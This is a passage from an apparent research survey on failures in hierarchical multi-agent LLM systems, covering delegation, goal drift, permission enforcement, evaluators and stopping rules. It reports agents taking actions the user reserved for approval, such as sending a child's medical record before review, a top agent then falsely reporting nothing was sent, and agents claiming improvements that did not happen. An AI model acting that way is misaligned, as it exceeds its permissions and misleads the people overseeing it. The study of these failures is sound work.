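The gap also appears when one agent has to satisfy several requirements at once. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found the gap in several areas. Its clearest example is TravelPlanner (Xie et al., 2024), a benchmark in which an agent has to plan a multi-day trip that meets many constraints. In the original tests, GPT-4 produced a valid plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often.

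Part of this gap would arise even if the constraints were independent, because each added constraint is another chance to fail, as in a long chain of steps. But constraints on a trip are rarely independent. A hotel with the required room type may exceed the budget, and a cheaper flight may arrive too late for the first activity. The agent may have to break one constraint to meet another, much as the planner in the Sussman anomaly has to undo its first subgoal.

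Albayaydh and colleagues list three causes of failure from the benchmark's own error analysis. Agents lost sight of the overall task while working on a subgoal, failed to use the right tool when they needed information, and lost track of which constraints they had already met or broken. In the first and third cases, agents failed to relate local work to the whole task.

Later work raised the success rate to about 10% with o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, and to about 65% with external programs that checked and criticised the plans. Albayaydh and colleagues took all these figures from other papers and did not verify them. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 and o1-preview are far behind the models of 2026. But the increase with external checkers suggests that much of the difficulty was in noticing that a plan was invalid.

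TravelPlanner provides the first two of the three records, with results for individual constraints and for the whole plan. These results show that an agent can meet some constraints without the whole plan succeeding. But because TravelPlanner scores a finished plan, it does not show that an agent would keep working in that state. It also does not require delegation.

### What causes multi-agent systems to fail

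Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied failures in systems with several agents and organised them into a taxonomy called MAST. They read the records of seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 types of failure in three categories. Annotators applied these types consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Albayaydh and colleagues give these approximate shares:

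| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | Unclear roles, no rule for when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Lost information, conflicting assumptions |
| Verification and termination | 21% | Wrong acceptance criteria, stopping too early |

Coordination problems between agents account for more than a third of the observed failures, and verification problems for about a fifth. Better verification could help with more than that fifth, because a test of the whole task could also detect failures that began with an unclear role or a conflicting assumption, even if it could not repair them.

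The shares also can't be converted into a rate of stalls, because MAST has no separate category for them. The two-module loop could belong to any of the three categories, since the parent did not specify a library version, the two children made conflicting assumptions about it, and each child's tests covered only one module. MAST classifies the causes of failures but does not verify every subtask's result, so its categories can help researchers decide where to look for stalls but not estimate how common they are.

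Cemri and colleagues also found that several agents often performed little better than one, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' newer results. Changing prompts and communication rules was not enough to fix the failures that Cemri and colleagues studied.

### A million correct steps

Under the right conditions, successful subtasks can add up to a successful whole task even over a very long run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks needs at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks, but their success rate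 fell to zero with more disks.

The researchers' system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk puzzle without a single wrong move. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small model that does not reason at length before it answers. Each move was a separate subtask:

1. The software gives an agent the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent receives no other history.
2. The agent returns the next move and the position that results from it.
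3. If the answer is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, the software discards it. Such answers were more likely to be wrong.
4. Other agents answer the same question independently until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. The software passes the winning position to the agents for the next move.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for a vote. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). The following table applies this formula to all 1,048,575 moves, with p = 99.9% and independent errors:

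| Lead required | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

If an answer needs a lead of only one vote to win, the first answer always wins, so there is no real vote. Raising the required lead to three makes the whole task almost certain to succeed instead of certain to fail, because errors are rare and a wrong answer must now lead by three votes to be chosen.

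Voting only works if different agents do not keep making the same mistake. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move had an error in both. The full puzzle contained a few harder moves, one of which needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The method needs small subtasks because it counts votes together only if the answers match exactly. Long sequences of moves rarely match, since each contains more chances for an error. According to the researchers' formula, giving each agent 10,000 moves instead of one, with the same 99.9% accuracy, would make the whole run more than 10,000 times as expensive.

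Voting on whole attempts has a related problem. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2026 study of ten agents in which sampling several complete attempts did not reliably improve results. The agents often could not tell which attempt had solved the task.

### Why the known decomposition matters

Meyerson and colleagues gave every agent a strategy that solves the puzzle for any even number of disks, and they set each subtask to one move before the run. They did this to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can find one. They leave open how to find good decompositions automatically.

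With a correct strategy, the root distance is the number of moves left. Each correct move lowers it by one, so local progress and global progress are the same. Agents also cannot undo each other's work, because the software accepts one move at a time and each new agent starts from the position the last one left.

Without the strategy, it would be much harder to tell whether a move helps. The smallest disk reaches and leaves the target peg many times during a perfect solution. An agent that measured progress by the number of disks on the target peg would count many correct moves as steps backwards.

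Most tasks that people delegate have no such strategy. In a booking system, for example, nobody knows at the start how many subtasks there will be or which will affect each other. The parent has to work out the decomposition during the run, and MAKER's result does not show how well a model can do that.

Voting would not help in the two-module case either. A thousand agents assigned to module X could all vote to raise the library version to 2, and the vote in the next round would reverse it. Voting can make success reports more reliable, but it does not improve the decomposition.

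## Passing the original task down to every sub-agent

A sub-agent usually has only the information about the root task that its parent wrote into the subtask. One remedy is to give every node a root reference, meaning anything that lets the node relate its work to the root task. The simplest example is a copy of the user's request.

### What delegation loses

Suppose a request contains five constraints, and each has a 95% chance of surviving any one handoff. If losses are independent, an agent four levels below the root would receive all five with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, although each handoff looks reliable.

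Independence is a strong assumption, because one poorly written message can omit all five constraints. If they were always kept or dropped together, the figure would be 0.95⁴ ≈ 81%.

The loss rate also differs between handoffs. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 600 office tasks in which the user asks for preparatory work and reserves certain actions for later approval. For example, agents may prepare a batch of payments but not issue them. An LLM judge read the record of each run to check whether this restriction reached the agent doing the work. Of the 3,950 losses the judge located, 88% occurred at the first handoff, where the top agent restates the user's request. Even in hierarchies with three levels of delegation, the first handoff accounted for 72% of losses.

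The loss rate depended heavily on the model. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents lost the restriction in about 45% of runs, compared with about 1% for teams of the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano.

In one run, a school had asked a clinic for a child's immunisation record, and the user wanted a nurse to review the packet before anyone sent it. The top agent correctly passed this condition to two team supervisors. One supervisor forwarded an empty message to its two workers, and both sent the record to the school. A worker in the other team received the condition and stopped after drafting the packet. The top agent then reported that nothing had been sent.

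Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, describe other faulty handoffs in a simulated company. Its 11 agents belong to six departments, and each has its own tools and memory, so an agent often has to ask another for help. The faults fall into three groups:

- The agent never asks. An HR agent's task included emails and a meeting, but it did not pass them to the agent responsible for such work.
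- The request lacks something essential. One agent asked another to publish an article without including the text. The second agent asked for it, but the process ended without an answer.
- The request comes too early. A developer agent asked a testing agent to change a file on a branch that did not exist yet. It created the branch later but never repeated the request.

These are case studies and don't include rates. They fit another observation by Yu and colleagues, that the agent responsible for knowledge articles did considerably better when it received the task directly than when it came late in a chain.

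A copy of the user's request would help with only some of these faults. It could supply the missing article if the user had included its text, but it would not show whether the branch exists.

### Drift while the goal is still in view

An agent can also stray from a goal that is still in its context. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to competing ones. They call the tendency to deviate from the original goal over time "goal drift".

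The agents managed a simulated share portfolio. The version closest to delegation gave an agent a temporary goal, as a subtask does. The agent's main goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but it first had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards that goal, and then switch back.

All four models drifted more after longer temporary phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps (more than 90,000 tokens). Agents were more likely to keep shares that no longer fitted the goal than to buy new ones that didn't fit.

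These agents had the original goal in their system prompt throughout. To test whether distance from that text explained the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, and the agents drifted much less. When the researchers replaced the agents' own messages with meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of such messages. This suggests that the agents were continuing a pattern in their context, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

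Stating the goal more emphatically, with wording such as "your one and only goal", significantly reduced drift in every model when outside messages pushed the agents towards a competing goal. It was not enough when the agents first had to pursue a temporary goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under outside pressure alone, these models showed practically no drift in 30 steps. When the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning mostly continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. In a second simulation, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room queue, most models recovered.

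Neither study involved delegation, but both are relevant to what a parent should pass down. If the parent copies its whole history into the child's context, the child gets the user's request, but also any bad pattern the parent had fallen into. Copying only the request into a new context avoids this.

### Four forms of root reference

A parent can pass down four things, including the text of the request. The following table shows all four for a booking system.

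| Root reference | Example | What a node can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The verbatim task | The user's request, including "no double bookings" | Requirements missing from its subtask |
| The acceptance test | A script that tries to book one slot twice | Whether the program meets a requirement now |
| A shared record of state | A list of decisions, changes and open requirements | What other nodes have done, and why |
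| A common measure of remaining work | The number of acceptance checks that still fail | Whether the remaining work is shrinking |

Only the verbatim task is always available to pass down. Users rarely supply a full acceptance test, so an agent often has to write one and may leave out the same requirement it left out of the plan.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes one kind of shared record, in which each delegation has an identifier and can point to the delegation it came from. This makes it possible to find every action that followed from one request, even if a sub-agent ran in a separate system. The record covers actions and permissions. If a user asked for a summary of quarterly sales, it would show that an agent opened the sales file, but not whether the summary was any closer to completion.

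A common measure is the hardest to obtain, and the number of failing checks is only a crude substitute for the root distance V.

### One delegation that uses all four

Suppose the acceptance test for the booking system has 12 checks, of which seven pass. Check 9 tries to book the same slot from two accounts and passes only if the program refuses one of them. A delegation could then work as follows:

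1. The parent writes the subtask "prevent two customers from booking the same slot". It attaches the user's request, the 12 checks and the shared record, which notes that the payment form holds a slot for ten minutes.
2. The child names the root requirement that its subtask serves, which here is the one behind check 9. If it can't find one, it returns the subtask with a question.
3. Before changing anything, the child runs all 12 checks and saves the result.
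4. It changes the booking code, tests its own work and runs the 12 checks again.
5. It returns both sets of results and a list of changed files. It also adds to the record that the database now rejects a second booking, so the payment form has to handle a refusal.
6. The parent reruns the checks itself. Eight now pass, including all seven from before, so the number of failing checks has fallen from five to four.

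If check 9 had passed but a payment check had started failing, the count would have stayed at five. The child could still truthfully report that its subtask was done, but the parent would know immediately that the work had broken something else.

Naming a requirement is weak protection by itself because a model can claim that almost any subtask serves the root task, while test results are harder to explain away. In the website migration, for example, a model could claim that "set criteria for each phase" serves "move the website".

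But a parent that accepts only subtasks with a measurable effect would reject necessary groundwork. For example, creating an empty booking table doesn't make any checks pass, even though the rest of the program needs it. The parent could accept such a subtask if the child names the later work that depends on it. It could also set a limit, depending on the task, on how many subtasks in a row may leave the number of passing checks unchanged.

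### How ReCAP restores the parent's plan

*ReCAP* implements a related idea. After each subtask, it reminds the model of the parent's plan. All levels of the recursion share one conversation with a single model, so the "parent" and "child" are levels of a plan and not separate agents. The procedure is:

1. The model writes down its reasoning and a complete, ordered list of subtasks.
2. If the first subtask is an action that the environment allows, the software executes it and adds the result to the conversation.
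3. Otherwise, the same procedure runs on that subtask, one level down.
4. When the subtask ends, whether or not it succeeded, the software adds the parent's reasoning and remaining subtasks to the conversation again.
5. The model revises the remaining list and returns to step 2, until the list is empty.

Planning the full list in step 1 gives the model an overall direction, and executing only the first item lets it adapt the rest. Step 4 matters because the software typically keeps only the last 64 rounds of conversation, which may no longer include the parent's original plan after a long subtask.

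The main experiments used GPT-4o and allowed one attempt per task. For the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, the model was GPT-4.1.

| Benchmark | ReCAP | ReAct | ADaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, each action finishes at once | 70.0% | 38.0% | 40.0% |
| Cooking, some actions take time | 53.0% | 24.0% | 14.0% |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 91.0% | 84.0% | 71.6% |
| Checking factual claims (FEVER) | 63.5% | 63.5% | not tested |
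| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 44.8% | 39.6% | not tested |

ADaPT's score on the household tasks comes from GPT-3.5, so it isn't comparable with the other scores in that row. Gains were largest in cooking, where recipes need 10 to 82 steps, and there were none in fact checking, which takes at most 10. This is consistent with the benefit coming from keeping a plan the model would otherwise lose.

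ReCAP also avoided a stall-like loop. The agent needed to cut an onion, but a piece of lettuce was on the cutting board. ReAct kept stacking the onion on the lettuce and taking it off again. ReCAP returned to the higher-level plan, moved the lettuce to a table and then cut the onion.

But the results do not show how much the restored plan contributed. The ablations, in which the researchers removed or changed one part of the method at a time, covered a single burger recipe:

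| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| All earlier reasoning restored, not just the latest | 70% |
| No written reasoning at any point | 60% |
| Reasoning left out when returning to the parent | 55% |
| At most four levels | 60% |
| At most three levels | 10% |
| At most two levels | 0% |

No version removed step 4 entirely. The closest version left out the reasoning on return, which lowered the success rate from 80% to 55%. *ReCAP* calls this a significant decline, but calls the 60% success rate without any written reasoning comparable to the original. The two results are only five points apart, which is too close to support such different conclusions. The clearest result is that the model needed enough levels to break the recipe down into actions.

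ReCAP cost $118.40 to run on the 134 household tasks, compared with $37.89 for ReAct, and some of the gain could come from the extra model calls.

Even if step 4 works as intended, it restores the parent's plan, not the user's requirements. If the plan for a booking system doesn't address double bookings, the model receives the same incomplete plan after every subtask.

### The user's request or the delegation chain

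Xu and colleagues tested more directly whether a system should return to the original request or rely on what agents pass along. They compared two ways to enforce the user's restrictions.

In the Source method, a separate model reads the user's request and the list of tools before the run and writes one rule for each tool. The rule specifies what the agents may use the tool for and whether they may use it immediately, only after approval, or never. Every tool call during the run must pass a check against these rules, whatever the agents have told each other.

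The Chain method starts with the same rules but passes them from agent to agent. At each handoff, a model without access to the user's request adapts the rules to the next agent's subtask. The software lets the model tighten rules but not loosen them.

The table below shows the share of tasks in which agents carried out a reserved action and the share in which they completed all the required work. Each figure covers eight arrangements of agents, four hierarchies and four networks of equals. The completion rates without a defence are derived from the reported changes, except for Sol's, which is derived from the separate results.

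| Model | Reserved actions: no defence | Source | Chain | Completed: no defence | Source | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 90.1% | 91.2% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 94.7% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
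| Sol leading Nano agents | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 89.7% | 57.9% |

Chain prevented almost every reserved action, but it also blocked much of the work the user had asked for. For Qwen3.7 Plus, it blocked 54.5% of the required tool calls that agents attempted. Delegating agents could not foresee which tools the agents further down would need, and nothing later in the chain could restore a permission. On average, completion fell by about 16 points with Chain and 1.6 points with Source.

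Source's remaining violations make it look worse than it is, because the experiment had no real user and the software automatically approved every request for confirmation. When Xu and colleagues rescored the runs as if the user had refused every request, reserved actions occurred in at most 0.1% of tasks. Completion fell by a further 5.75 points for Sol and by about one point or less for the others.

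These results favour the original request over a version that has passed through several agents. But Chain is a strict design, and a variant that let agents ask the root for a missing permission might have done better.

Giving agents a restriction doesn't ensure that they follow it. In three-level hierarchies without a defence, Qwen3.7 Plus carried out reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found a lost or weakened restriction in only 1.3%. So in at least 32% of tasks, an agent took a reserved action even though the judge found that the restriction had survived. In a test against human labels, the judge missed about one in six losses, far too few to explain the difference. Source adds policy text to the agents' prompts, but it also checks each call before the call takes effect, and this check doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation.

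Checking permission is also easier than checking progress. A program can check the action "send the record" against a rule before the record leaves the clinic, but it usually can't determine from one code edit whether a booking system is closer to completion.

### Applying the four forms to the two modules

In the two-module case, two child agents keep reversing each other's choice of library version. Each form of root reference would change that loop differently.

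If the child assigned to module X received the verbatim task, it would know that the program also needs module Y. It might then run Y's tests, but nothing requires it to, and the user's request probably doesn't mention library versions. Kotawala's specialists still produced incoherent forecasts when they received one another's estimates and the rule that connected their answers. Passing down the task text alone may therefore not stop the loop.

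An acceptance test that runs both modules with the same library version exposes the conflict in the first round. When the child raises the version to 2, X passes but Y fails, so the test fails. The child can still say that its subtask is done, but it now has evidence that the program is no closer to working. Someone still has to rewrite Y's call for version 2. If the child doesn't have permission to edit Y, it should return the conflict to the parent, which can assign the rewrite as a new subtask.

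With a shared record, the first child would note that it chose version 2 because X calls a function missing from version 1. The second child could read this before lowering the version and would have a reason to rewrite Y's call instead. This works only if the first child records its reason and the second looks for it. If both work at the same time, each may read the record before the other has written anything.

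A common measure, such as the number of modules that fail with the current version, would stay at 1. After two or three rounds, the parent would have good evidence of a stall but no information about its cause.

The acceptance test detects the conflict and the record explains it, but the parent still has to change the subtasks it assigns.

### Costs and objections

Copying the request to every node uses fewer tokens than it may seem. A tree with four children per parent and four levels below the root has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 nodes, so a 500-token request takes up 170,500 tokens across the tree. Each call sends the node's context to the model again, so with 20 calls per node, the request accounts for 3.41 million input tokens.

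The 15 agents in Xu and colleagues' three-level hierarchies used about 9,000 to 16,000 tokens each, so giving each agent a 500-token copy of the original task would add roughly 3% to 6%. Source, which also checks every call, added 7% to 19%.

Acceptance tests can take much more computing time. If the full test takes ten minutes, running it once at each of the 256 bottom nodes takes almost 43 hours of computing time. To reduce this, the bottom nodes can run only the checks for the requirement they named, while nodes higher up run the full test.

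A more serious objection is that a child given the whole task may try to do all of it. Yu and colleagues describe a developer agent that created a checklist file and then asked the testing agent to create the same file, which the testing agent failed to do because the file already existed. Passing the original task down could make such duplication more common, so the subtask has to state which part belongs to the child.

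Agents can have direct access to the request without overstepping it. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a single agent with the full request took reserved actions in only 0.4% of tasks, compared with 11.7% for hierarchies. However, the single agent was instructed to stay within the request, while supervisors were instructed to use any remaining relevant tools before finishing. The hierarchies also made many more tool calls. The gap therefore can't be attributed to seeing the request alone.

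The root task and the subtask can also contradict each other. Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning usually followed the user message. A child that receives the root task in one place and its subtask in the other could likewise follow either one. The parent can avoid this by telling the child to report contradictions instead of choosing between the tasks.

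Some sub-agents should not receive the full request because it may contain salary data or medical details that are irrelevant to their subtask. The parent agent can instead pass on just the relevant requirement and its test.

Finally, an agent at the bottom of the tree may be unable to judge whether the root task is complete. An agent that corrects a date format, for example, can't decide whether the booking system is ready for customers. It only needs to show which requirement the date format affects and whether the corresponding check now passes.

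### How directly the evidence tests a root reference

None of these experiments varies only the reference to the original task in a hierarchy of separate agents. ReCAP combines the restored plan with other changes, and Xu and colleagues tested permissions, not progress. Arike and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by changing only the wording of the goal, but their agents worked alone.

A direct test would keep the model, tools, budget and first set of subtasks the same. Some sub-agents would receive only their subtask, some would also receive the user's request, and some would receive the request plus an acceptance test or a shared record. Another group would receive their subtask and irrelevant text of the same length as the request, to rule out an effect of longer prompts. Researchers would use tasks in which interference is possible, check the root task after every subtask and count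 the runs that continued without progress.

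## Checking the whole task and deciding when to stop

A whole-task check tests the root task's success condition, for example by running the program that the user asked for. Counting finished subtasks is easier, and some systems rely on it to decide whether to stop. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that looks for unfinished items on its task list before it lets a run end. This catches forgotten items, but in the two-module case, where two children keep reversing each other's choice of library version, every item could be ticked while the program still fails.

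### Where to place the check

A system can check the whole task after each child finishes, when a parent merges its children's results, or once at the end. Suppose a run has 40 subtasks, assigned by eight parents with five each, and the check takes six minutes. Checking after every subtask would take four hours in total, checking when each of the eight parents merges its results would take 48 minutes, and checking once at the end would take six minutes.

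| Placement | Checks | Total time | Subtasks that may have caused a new failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each child | 40 | 4 hours | 1 |
| At each parent's merge | 8 | 48 minutes | 5 |
| At the end | 1 | 6 minutes | 40 |

Checking the whole task after each child finishes catches interference as soon as it happens and identifies the subtask responsible. This works best when children run one at a time. If they edit the same files at the same time, the check may fail because of a sibling's half-finished work. Giving each child its own copy of the files prevents this, but conflicts between the copies don't appear until the merge.

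Some faults cannot appear until the agents' results are combined. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family trip with a $3,000 budget. One agent collects lodging and transport options, and a second combines lodging for $2,880 with transport for $720. Each choice is valid by itself, but together they exceed the budget by $600.

Checking only at the end takes little time, and the final check is the only one that covers mistakes the root makes when it assembles the final answer. However, a stalled parent may never reach the end, because it keeps creating subtasks. A failure found at the end is also harder to trace. If the system saved the state after every subtask, it can test the middle state, rule out half of the subtasks and repeat. Six more checks, or 36 minutes, are enough to find which of the 40 subtasks broke something that used to work. This search does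 not help with a requirement that the program never met.

A reasonable compromise is to run a few fast checks after each child and the full check at every merge and at the end.

### The progress-mirage experiment

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested whether an LLM could read an agent's work and judge whether the whole task had advanced. They used a task where the result was not visible in the work itself. They use the term "progress mirage" for a loop that reports progress while the real outcome stagnates or gets worse.

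An agent edited a small website to increase sign-ups. It could change the landing page, the steps of the sign-up process and the marketing text. A simulator then counted sign-ups from a fixed group of artificial users, based on whether the site had a clear call to action, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent had no access to the simulator, and Park and Choi verified this at the start of every run.

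In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. The software kept accepted changes, undid rejected ones and gave the agent feedback. The agent, its tools and its task were always the same, but there were three different evaluators:

- The first relied on the agent's own report, and accepted any change that the agent had made and justified.
- The second was a judge, a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. It did not see the number of sign-ups. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that make a page heavier.
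- The third accepted a change only if the simulator counted more sign-ups than before.

Each of the three evaluators had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but sign-ups did not rise in 56% of them. The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes without a gain | Real gains rejected | Best sign-ups during the run | Sign-ups at the end |
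|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 6.0 of 6 | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 3.0 of 6 | 44% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 2.7 of 6 | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Only the first two rows are findings. The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because this evaluator accepts exactly the changes that raise the count.

One run with the agent's own report shows how the loss happened. The first three changes removed unnecessary steps and added a clear call to action, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three added social proof, an email field and a customer quote. The agent expected all three to help, but each reduced sign-ups, and the run ended with 91.

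The judge erred in both directions. It accepted a new page header with a list of benefits as a clean change, and sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites after flagging their links as broken, although they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups. It could calculate the page's size from the files, but it had no information about how strongly page size affected these users.

One of the judge's supposed errors looks like good judgment. When the agent removed the email verification step, the judge objected that this would only add unverified sign-ups. The simulator counted those sign-ups anyway, so the count rose by 7. An outside measurement that covers only part of what the user wants can therefore reward the wrong thing.

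Park and Choi then ran a control task in which success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could verify from the files, such as an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge accepted every change that met an additional requirement and rejected every change that did not. The evaluator that trusted the agent's report still accepted every change, although half of them achieved nothing. So the judge could evaluate changes when it had the relevant information, but the agent's own claims were useless on both tasks.

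In a further test, the agent received only the third evaluator's decision to accept or reject the change, without the numbers. These runs ended with 110.0 sign-ups on average, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. This suggests that most of the benefit came from blocking harmful changes, although with three runs per version, the numbers may still have had a smaller effect.

The experiment is a preliminary pilot with one agent model and one open-ended task. The judge's percentages come from accepting 4 of the 10 changes that brought no gain and 5 of the 8 that did, a difference that could easily be chance. Park and Choi also had not frozen their registered plan before the pilot, and they changed their definition of a mirage. The original definition counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition all three evaluators score zero. The new definition is more sensible,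 since a change that loses sign-ups is worse than one that does nothing. The size of the gap also depends on how they chose to weight each property in the simulator.

The experiment used a single agent in a loop, so applying its results to hierarchies is an inference. A parent that reads only its children's summaries has less information than this judge had, so it should do no better on this kind of task. Many coding tasks are closer to the control task, because the parent can read the requirements and run the tests.

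Park and Choi began the work after observing a real web service that a directing agent and its workers had run for six weeks. The system accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. It detected the stagnation and counted its analysis of the stagnation as progress. This case resembles a stalled hierarchy more closely than the experiment does, but it is a single anonymised case without a comparison.

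### Which stopping rules detect the two-module loop

The following table applies the common stopping rules to the two-module loop, in which exactly one module fails after every round.

| Rule | When it fires |
|---|---|
| Limit on each child's steps | Never |
| Limit of 20 rounds for the parent | After round 20 |
| Three identical tool calls | In round 3, in round 5 or never, depending on which calls count |
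| Same state as after the previous round | Never |
| Same state as at any earlier point | After round 2 |
| No new best result on the whole-task check for three rounds | After round 3 |

**Step and cost limits.** A limit on each child doesn't stop the loop because a child needs only one edit and a test run. A limit on the parent always does, but by round 20 the parent has run 20 useless subtasks. A much lower limit would also stop long tasks that are progressing well. OpenDev limits the main agent and gives each sub-agent a separate budget, so it would end this loop even if nothing else detected it.

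**Repeated-action fingerprints.** OpenDev also turns each tool call into a fingerprint, a short code computed from the tool's name and exact inputs, and keeps the last 20. If one of them appears three times, the software skips the calls for that turn and warns the agent to try something else. If the agent repeats the call after the warning, the software pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. Bui added the pause because a model can ignore a warning.

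This works well for an agent that keeps trying to read a file that does not exist. But in the two-module loop, no child repeats a call if each child has its own list of calls. The parent assigns "make module X pass its tests" in rounds 1, 3 and 5, so its third identical call comes in round 5. If it instead writes "fix the failing tests in module X" the second time, the fingerprint changes and the rule may never fire.

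The parent also runs the program with the same command at the start of each round, which would trigger the alarm in round 3. The alarm would be correct only by chance, because a parent that is making progress should also rerun the same test after every change. A developer who exempts test commands to avoid such false alarms would also lose the early detection in this case.

**Unchanged state.** A program can compare the files instead of the calls. It should check them against every earlier state, since round 2 restores exactly the files that the run started with. Checking only the previous round would miss this loop because the version changes every time. Checking every state adds little overhead, as the software can store a short hash of each one, and OpenDev already saves snapshots to undo individual steps. The match has to be exact, so a new log file or a reworded comment makes an otherwise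 identical state look new. The comparison should therefore leave out files that do not affect the result.

The **no-improvement rule** stops a run when the whole-task check has not reached a new best value for k rounds. It doesn't depend on how the parent words its subtasks or on what the children edit. It must compare each result with the best so far, not with the previous one. If the number of failing checks goes 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, every second round improves on the one before, but none improves on the starting value.

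The right k depends on how often a healthy run improves its result on the check. Suppose a healthy run has a 40% chance of a new best result in each round. It will then go three rounds without one 22% of the time (0.6³), five rounds 8% of the time and eight rounds under 2%. A small k detects stalls early but causes many false alarms, so the first response to an alarm should be mild. The check also needs enough separate parts to register partial progress. If it tests only whether the whole program works, the rule will fire during almost any long task.

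Comparing states gives the earliest warning of a loop like this one. The whole-task rule covers loops that never return to exactly the same state. A total budget limit is still necessary in case both fail.

### The order-gap criterion

Another approach is to stop when new information no longer changes the system's conclusions. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this for systems that alternate between expansion, which adds a new piece of evidence, and consolidation, which tidies up what the system already has, for example by resolving contradictions and merging duplicates.

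Let θ be the system's current state, written as a list of numbers that represent its claims, open questions and confidence. Let Pₑ be expansion with evidence e, and let Q be consolidation. The order-gap is the distance between the results of doing the two operations in either order:

Ω(θ; e) = ‖Q(Pₑ(θ)) − Pₑ(Q(θ))‖

If the evidence would change how the system resolves a contradiction, the resulting state depends on whether the evidence arrives before or after consolidation, so the gap is large. If both orders give nearly the same state, the evidence probably matters little. The rule stops the run when the average gap over the last w steps falls below a threshold ε, or when the run reaches a fixed budget.

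Guha and colleagues illustrate this with a state of two numbers, the system's confidence c and its remaining uncertainty u. In their example, the gap works out as

Ω = ραₑ(1 − c)u

where αₑ is the relevance of the evidence and ρ = 0.9 is a constant for consolidation. The run starts at c = 0.20 and u = 0.80 and receives five pieces of evidence, of which only the second and third are highly relevant. The gaps are 0.029, 0.131, 0.043, 0.001 and 0.000. With an average over two steps and a threshold of 0.025, the run stops after step 4 with a confidence of 0.718. Continuing to step 5 would have raised it only to 0.732.

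The same formula shows how the rule can fail. If every piece of evidence is as weak as the first (α = 0.05), the first two gaps are 0.029 and 0.019. Their average is 0.024, so the run stops after step 2 with a confidence of only 0.278, because the state settled when nothing relevant arrived. Guha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest checking, for each open question, whether the system could obtain any relevant evidence.

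They also prove when the gap is informative near a settled state. For every direction in which the state could still be wrong, at least one available piece of evidence must make the two orders differ, at least to a first approximation. This condition rules out a gap that is small only because of an algebraic coincidence. It doesn't show that the system is near the settled state or that the settled state is correct. The criterion hasn't been tested experimentally, and applying it to a real agent would require a way to turn the agent's notes into numbers.

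A settled state may justify ending information gathering in a hierarchy, but it does not show that the task has succeeded. In the two-module case, once the parent has established that X needs version 2 and Y needs version 1, another test run gives it no new information. The program still does not work, even though the parent's conclusions are stable and correct.

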